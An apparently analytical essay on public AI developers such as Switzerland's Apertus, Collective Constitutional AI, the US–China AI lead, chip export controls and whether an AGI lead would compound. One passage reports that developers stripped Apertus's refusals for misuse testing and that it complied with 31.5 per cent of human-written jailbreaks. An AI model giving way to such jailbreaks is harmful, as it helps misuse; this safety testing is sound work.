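Adapting an existing model takes much less electricity than training a new one, even when developers do more than fine-tune it. Apertus's developers pre-trained its first version on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. To add images and sound for version 1.5, they continued pre-training with 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. This took about 2 million chip-hours and an estimated 1.1 gigawatt-hours.

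That estimate leaves out fine-tuning, testing and trial runs. The project's whole allocation was 9 million chip-hours, more than four times what the main runs used. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, this would cost $27 million before salaries. A small country can afford that, but a government that budgets only for the main training run will run out of money.

An adapted model also inherits faults. In some languages, Apertus sometimes names another company as its maker, plausibly because its pre-training data contained text from other companies' chatbots. In one test, the larger model answered about 60 per cent of short factual questions falsely, slightly more than its predecessor, although another AI model marked the answers. Researchers also found that Apertus relies on larger languages to handle related, less common ones. When they suppressed the larger language's influence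 inside the smaller model, translation into Galician and Afrikaans got worse. A government that wants good AI in a small language may therefore need more than extra examples of that language.

The project also depends partly on American companies. Its public supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, and the developers relied on OpenAI models to mark some of their tests.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A developer can publish a charter without letting the public write it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether ordinary people could supply the principles for such a charter. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not allow them to do the same for race. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because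 a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not meet, such as reporting illegal activity.

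An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. To score each statement *s*, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. If 95 per cent of one group and half of the other agree, the statement scores only 0.475. If 86 per cent of both agree, it scores 0.74. The researchers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

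*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits this, since a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. A more serious weakness is that the process drops most of the questions that divide people, which are the ones a democracy most needs to decide. The researchers also left the model to balance conflicting principles.

Huang and colleagues reworded each accepted statement as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model uses such principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices guide further training by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the pre-training data and the random seeds, so they could attribute differences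 between the models to the constitutions.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two models compared as follows:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
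| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, rating by human testers | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias in nine categories (BBQ) | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to the views of US political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher for every group |

The public model's clearest gain is its lower bias, which came with no measurable loss of ability. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other. The public model resembled every political group less, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. It was more forthcoming on matters of evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. Human testers' ratings of the two models on harm differed by a barely significant amount, but the paper calls the scale "harmfulness" in one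 place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

None of these tests directly measures whether a model obeys its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model follows a specific principle. The Apertus charter score is one attempt to measure adherence, though only to the charter as a whole. Anthropic has used a little of the public's work. Its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports that it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to Claude's constitution.

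The participants had a say, but the researchers moderated the statements and set the cut-off, and Anthropic alone decided what to adopt. A public laboratory could run the same process and commit in advance to using the result.

### What public developers have built

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with 8 billion parameters in the smaller model and 70 billion in the larger. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, as CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, announced. Anyone can use it online through the Public AI service or download it. Xu and colleagues compared the larger model with others of its class, including EuroLLM, a European research project with EU funding, and open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). The scores are percentages, with the models' extended reasoning switched off:

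| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | EuroLLM (22B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 49.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

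Apertus improved a great deal in ten months, but models less than half its size still beat it, even on questions about Switzerland. The Alibaba and Google models in the table are not frontier models themselves. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was around two years behind the best American models when it launched.

Teo and Damiano Binaghi, a colleague of Magnolfi, attribute part of the gap to openness, since Apertus's developers use only openly available data and respect website owners who opt out. Openness cannot explain the whole gap, because OLMo 3.1 is also fully open and scored much higher on a 2024 mathematics competition. The 32-billion-parameter model, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, scored 80 per cent with reasoning switched on, while the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 28 per cent.

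Usage is harder to measure than performance. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads but only about 70 outside deployments that the developers know of. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers questions from the city's residents. Version 1.5 did better than the first version, but its answers still strayed too far from the sources, and Liip has not used the model for clients. Apertus is good enough for translating sensitive documents but much less reliable as a general assistant.

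Version 2.0 is already in training on thousands of chips. According to Blick, project co-lead Imanol Schlag says it will be the largest model the Swiss can train on their own infrastructure. The developers plan to release it in 2027 and are focusing on programming, mathematics and agents, where the current version is weak.

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed something much larger, a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. It compared the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva run jointly by European states. The comparison is loose, because CERN has a common research programme and its own scientific staff, while a computing centre gives companies and researchers somewhere to train their models. A shared laboratory would also need staff to build its own models, and member states would have to agree on what those models are for.

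Smaller countries can also cooperate by reusing one another's work, as Singapore did with Apertus. In September 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative reported on a summit about global collaboration for builders of open models. Reuse needs no treaty or joint budget, so it is easier to arrange than Bengio's network. But it does not pool the partners' compute, so it is unlikely to produce a model that none of them could have built alone.

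### Would public projects join the race?

A public project could become one more competitor and speed up the race. Apertus hardly adds to the pressure, because no frontier company will hurry because of a model that trails mid-sized ones from Google and Alibaba. But this argument weakens as public projects improve, and it does not apply to Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal.

They want the United States to stay at the forefront of AI, with public employees building frontier models. If a superintelligence ever emerges, they would prefer that officials encounter it first, in a closed, classified facility. They argue that the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples, while companies have an incentive to release products early. Building AI this way may make an accident less likely, but it would also give Chinese leaders good reason to see the programme as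 a bid for military advantage and respond with their own.

Sitaraman and Pascal say that public researchers need frontier models to do serious safety research. But a government can get the access that much of this work requires without building the models itself. CAISI already tests American and Chinese models. This testing requires skilled staff and enough compute, but it costs far less than a frontier training run.

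A government could combine testers of this kind with modest models for public services. This would give it much of the expertise that Sitaraman and Pascal want without adding another competitor to the AGI race. But the government would still depend on private companies for the most capable AI, and could do little if they withdrew it.

### Do published weights help dictators and criminals?

Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the dispute over open weights, but a public developer has to decide before each release whether to publish the weights, because it can't recall them once others have copied them. Users can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so Xu and colleagues made versions of Apertus with the refusals removed, tested those versions for dangerous uses, and gave outside evaluators access.

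With its refusals in place, the smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3 per cent of direct harmful requests and 31.5 per cent of those that used human-written jailbreaks. The developers say the main defence against misuse is that Apertus is not capable enough to be of much help. That defence weakens as Apertus improves, so each better version is riskier to publish.

For now, releasing Switzerland's Apertus adds little to what criminals and dictators can already download, because Chinese developers publish stronger models, such as GLM-5.2. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites the US government's 2024 position that nobody could yet tell whether open models added more risks than benefits, but that position predates models like Claude Mythos Preview.

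Democracies also take risks if they publish none of their models. CNAS's *Open Source AI* (2024) argues that whoever controls the open AI ecosystem will have great influence, and that China is trying to lead in AI. If China succeeded, governments that cannot afford to build their own models would adapt Chinese ones, with any censorship they contain. Bengio worries that limits on releasing powerful models could leave a few laboratories with excessive power, although he wants his own network to work in secret.

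Whether to publish a model therefore depends largely on how capable it is. Publishing one like Apertus gives hospitals, researchers and small countries something they can inspect and adapt, but publishing a frontier model would give it to every rival government at once and end the lead on which the entente strategy depends. A public laboratory that reached the frontier would probably have to keep its best weights secret, at least for a time, and ask citizens to trust work they could not inspect.

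## How far ahead are the democracies, and is China racing?

The entente strategy depends on a lead over China, so the size of that lead matters. American companies are a few months ahead in models and much further ahead in compute. It is less clear that China is trying to reach AGI first, because its government writes mostly about spreading AI through industry.

### The lead in models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This compares the two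 countries only indirectly, but Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between China and the United States may now be near the low end of its range.

Others think the gap is larger and growing. The forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* took its figure from an evaluation published in May 2026 by CAISI, the US government's testing body. One participant read the results as showing that DeepSeek's model was well tuned for public tests but weaker on tasks its developers had not seen. The participant's less charitable reading was that the US government had found American models best on tests only it can run.

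Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert scores into months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6. That is higher than the score of GPT-5 (150), which was then eight months old, but lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. An analyst could therefore report a gap of five months or eight. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's models and measure the distance between the lines. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model that month.

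Test scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. Nobody can convert that figure into months, and a test can no longer show how far apart the best models are once they answer nearly every question correctly. Comparisons of released models also miss those that companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

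Together, these estimates suggest the lead in spring 2026 was about four to eight months. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and Aschenbrenner wanted two years so that the United States would have time to pause for safety.

### The lead in compute

Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips. It found that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The analysis measured computing power as total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Anthropic also cites a study which estimated that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

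The first comparison covers the output of one company in each country. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors, and all the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent. The second better reflects what each side can use, but it assumes tighter controls, so the present ratio is probably lower. The White House puts the American share of the world's compute at 74 per cent, which implies that the United States has at least 2.8 times as much as China. Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose which studies to cite, but none of the other evidence suggests that China is close.

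American companies also have far more money. According to Caixin Global, private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion. The Next Web (2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese spending at 23 to 1, but warns that the gap may be smaller than it looks. One reason is that private investment excludes the Chinese state's spending.

So far, this advantage in compute has bought surprisingly little time. Epoch AI estimates how many calculations developers used to train some of the models it ranks:

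| Model | Country | Released | ECI score | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 126.0 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 147.4 | 500 (speculative) |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |

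If the estimates are right, OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 scored less than two points higher, but Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, so its developers could use newer methods. A leading developer also spends a lot of compute finding out what works. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that once proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design that are now industry standards. Anthropic puts more weight on distillation and smuggled chips, though both explanations could be true.

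Compute still matters after a laboratory has trained its model. A Chinese company that matches an American model half a year later may not have enough chips to serve as many customers or run as many copies of its model to do research. If AI systems take over more of AI research, as Anthropic and OpenAI expect, the shortage of chips could delay China more than it has so far.

### How export controls work, and how companies get round them

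In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

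Some chips are smuggled into China. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Other chips went to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for exports worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Financial Express' *US closes loophole* reports that for nearly a year afterwards, these subsidiaries may have been able to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without a licence. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia says it could not have made such sales because the Commerce Department had already told it they required a licence. New guidance closed the loophole in 2026 but let data centres keep using the chips they had.

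Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. The Financial Times, cited by Anthropic, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting abroad and another 7 per cent by smuggling (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

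Distillation reduces the need for chips. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own training data. Distillation still requires some compute, so chip controls can limit it but not stop it.

China's factories cannot yet fill the gap. They lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

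Nvidia and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, oppose tight controls. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. But selling chips to China cannot keep it dependent if it does not want to buy them, and Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. Still, Bessent also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

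Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be if the export controls had never existed. Chinese laboratories have stayed within about a year of the frontier since 2022 despite leaky controls, but this is little evidence of how well tight controls would work.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule restricting the remote rental of advanced chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owners start renting them out in this way.

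Twelve million TPP is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could have completed the main training runs of Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 in roughly four months, but frontier models take far more computing. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that share their work. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected data centres, which would help it more with serving customers than with training a large model.

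The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list and notes that BIS has repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the weights of advanced models. The government had never enforced those controls, but repealing them is odd for a policy meant to protect a lead, since a rival with a copy of the weights wouldn't have to train the model.

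The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The agency had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so the rule's effects will not be clear before 2027.

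The administration is not united behind it either. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested that same week that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced.

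China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. But a week later, China extended the suspension of an export ban that it could have reinstated in retaliation. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The suspension will continue until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

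China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which manufacturers need for some chips and military equipment. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington's next move on chips goes further. Each new control on chips therefore risks a mineral shortage, and the United States can hold China back only as far as it is willing to accept that risk.

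### Is China racing to AGI?

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models. In 2017 the State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and the government's five-year plan released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Anthropic reports that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for hacking. Their strategists hope that AI will help them catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.

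None of this amounts to a state programme to build AGI first, and specialists on Chinese policy doubt that there is one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to use AI across industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's main economic planning agency, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

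Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". When the five-year plan uses the term, Chinese officials may mean software with many uses rather than a machine that surpasses humans.

Official documents are weak evidence on their own, since a government planning a secret crash programme would not announce it. Chips and money are harder to hide. Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, which any serious state attempt at AGI would require, according to Transformer. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner,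 think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

However, China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says this approach suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers. Betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If a chip shortage is keeping China from racing, supporters of export controls can claim some of the credit, and China's priorities might change if chips became plentiful.

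China can focus on applications and still be competing. USCC describes a cycle in which cheap, open Chinese models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Developers on Hugging Face have made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic thinks China could gain an advantage even with slightly weaker models if it put them to use faster. The evidence fits the view that China's best laboratories are trying to catch up with the leading American ones, while its government cares more about using AI than about being first to AGI.

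### How Washington came to believe in a race

An article in Transformer argues that American companies did much to create the belief in an AGI race. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, and two others. In 2017, soon after China's plan came out, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to the New Yorker. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

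The idea gained influence through official bodies. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior Biden officials grew more worried about AGI. Many in Washington came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate, a view that the chip controls fitted well.

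Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to sell it fewer chips, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules. Officials should be suspicious of an argument used to support so many different requests, though it could still justify some of them.

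Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The article discloses this, and acknowledges that some people who warn of a race sincerely believe there is one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders act as if China were racing, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must race too. There is some evidence that American talk of a race affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. She recalls a Chinese participant at one meeting saying that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

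The reply is that the rivalry is real, regardless of who profits from talking about it. China and the United States restrict each other's access to chips and minerals, and both are preparing for wars fought with AI. Friendly summits have not changed this. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the meeting would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. Even Anthropic avoids calling the competition a race and prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage".

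This reply does not really answer Ó hÉigeartaigh, who objects to the claim that the rivals are competing to win everything by building AGI first. Two countries can compete for military power and export markets for decades without either trying to do that. There is strong evidence of this broader rivalry but little evidence that Beijing is in an all-out race to AGI.

### What this changes for the case for racing

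The case for racing is strongest if China would build AGI just as soon no matter what the United States did. But Chinese laboratories depend partly on American chips and models, so faster American progress also speeds up China's, and the gap in months may barely change. Tighter security and better enforcement of chip controls would probably do more to widen it. This supports maintaining a lead rather than racing at full speed, but it doesn't settle whether American companies could slow down without losing that lead.

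The same evidence gives supporters of a race a reason to worry. Chinese laboratories want to build AGI, and they have been only months behind American ones. If an American company succeeded, a Chinese one might follow within a year or so, even if Beijing's plans focus on factories. Being first would then matter only if the winner could do something decisive in that time.

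## Would the first to build AGI gain a lasting advantage?

A lead of a few months is worth great risks only if the leader can turn it into a decisive advantage, large enough for the leader to impose its will on all rivals. Definitions differ on how long the advantage must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of powerful AI, counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder can get its way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. A country could win a war with a brief advantage, but it would need a lasting one to keep AGI out of dictators' hands for good.

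### How a lead could compound

When AI helps with AI research, a better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, so the side that is ahead speeds up first. Its rival might stay the same number of months behind but fall further behind in ability, because each month brings more progress.

Suppose, as an illustration, that one side leads by six months, about the middle of the estimates for spring 2026, and that some measure of capability doubles every four months. The follower is one and a half doublings behind, so the leader scores 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as high. Now suppose that at a certain level AI takes over most of the research and capability starts to double every month. The leader reaches that level six months before the follower, and its capability doubles six times in the meantime. When the follower gets there, the leader is still six months ahead but now scores 2^6, or 64,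 times as high.

A score 64 times as high does not mean 64 times as much power. The result also depends on the fast pace lasting. If the leader doubled monthly for only two months and then returned to the old pace, it would be eight times ahead when the follower's own spurt began. Two months later, it would be back to 2.8 times ahead. So a short burst of progress gives the leader a temporary opportunity, but the follower cannot close the gap left by a long burst just by repeating the same steps.

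### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out when progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or training compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. But good ideas may also get harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself if

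return to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in ECI points, the units of Epoch AI's index. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows, and they set it at about 1 because both seem to triple each year. They put the capability gained from better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining term, the gain in research productivity from each extra ECI point, must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

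The present figure seems to be lower. Anthropic staff who answered a company survey said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the productivity gain averages about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high but also think the gain per point is rising, and an average over the whole period could hide a recent jump.

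The threshold is as uncertain as the estimates behind it. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. Using that figure in the same formula would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, in which case the loop might already be sustaining itself. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that a runaway acceleration has not begun, and it is little help in predicting whether one will begin next year.

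Several things could slow the loop. AI can propose ideas faster than a laboratory can test them. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. And AI may speed up work on some parts of a model while progress on others stays slow, causing a spurt of progress and then a stall.

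A shortage of chips for experiments would slow the leader, but it would slow a rival with fewer chips even more. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that an advantage in compute compounds into an advantage in algorithms and then into a lasting lead. The argument is sound, but it supports export controls more than haste, because the leader would benefit from having more chips even if both sides moved slowly.

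The acceleration might also be narrow. AI learns fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A country could therefore advance quickly in these fields while making ordinary progress in robotics or military logistics. That would give it a large advantage in hacking and a much smaller one on a battlefield.

Forecasters disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) whether growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system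 could build its own successor without help. Clark could be right even if a large acceleration is unlikely, because fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration if new ideas became hard enough to find.

### How far ahead would the winner have to be?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in the interest of even the country most likely to win. For much of the paper they accept what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and that a rival with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. But they doubt that being first would bring such an advantage.

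Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to imagine that, at some level, a one-level lead is enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that dominance would require a much larger lead, such as having level 30 AI while rivals have level 15. On this view, a small lead would make a country stronger but would not let it dominate its rivals.

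A lead that large is hard to build and keep. Catching up takes fewer resources than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a follower can distil the leader's models. It might also steal the weights. The paper rates AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five withstands the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. According to the paper, the companies are unlikely to reach level four or five within months. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

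The paper summarises its argument with a table of payoffs for two countries, A and B. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact size:

| What happens | Payoffs according to supporters of racing | Payoffs according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| Only A races | A 4, B 0 | A 3, B 0 |
| Both race | A 2, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |

Under the payoffs that supporters of racing assign, country A does better by racing whatever country B does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring domination, and the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. A then gains nothing by racing if B holds back, but still does better to race if it is certain that B will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, but argue that no country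 is certain to race and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so.

The change from 4 to 3 matters because it produces an exact tie. With a slightly smaller reduction, racing would still be the better choice whatever B did. The paper gives good reasons to lower the number but none for stopping at 3, so the table illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

The best reply is that AI research could accelerate so sharply that the leader would advance many levels before anyone caught up. Theft would then help less. If capability doubled every month, a copy stolen four months ago would be one-sixteenth as capable as the leader's current system, and the thief would still need chips to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. This is a strong reason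 to fear rapid progress, but it does not show that a leader who kept control would fail to dominate. The dispute therefore depends on whether alignment could keep up at that speed.

### From better models to more power

Even a large lead in AI models gives a country power over a rival only if it can put those models to use. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, points out that the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Military drones also need minerals, components, energy, trained engineers and transport to the battlefield. For example, a better American model would not quickly end China's control of the gallium supply.

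The usual answer is that AI would remove these obstacles too. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research and development in chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in every technology that matters for national security. Many AI researchers expect something similar. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

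Faster invention does not remove the delays in ordering weapons, building them, and training soldiers to use them. Five years is much longer than a six-month lead. A follower could copy the designs and, if it had more factories, might even deploy the weapons first.

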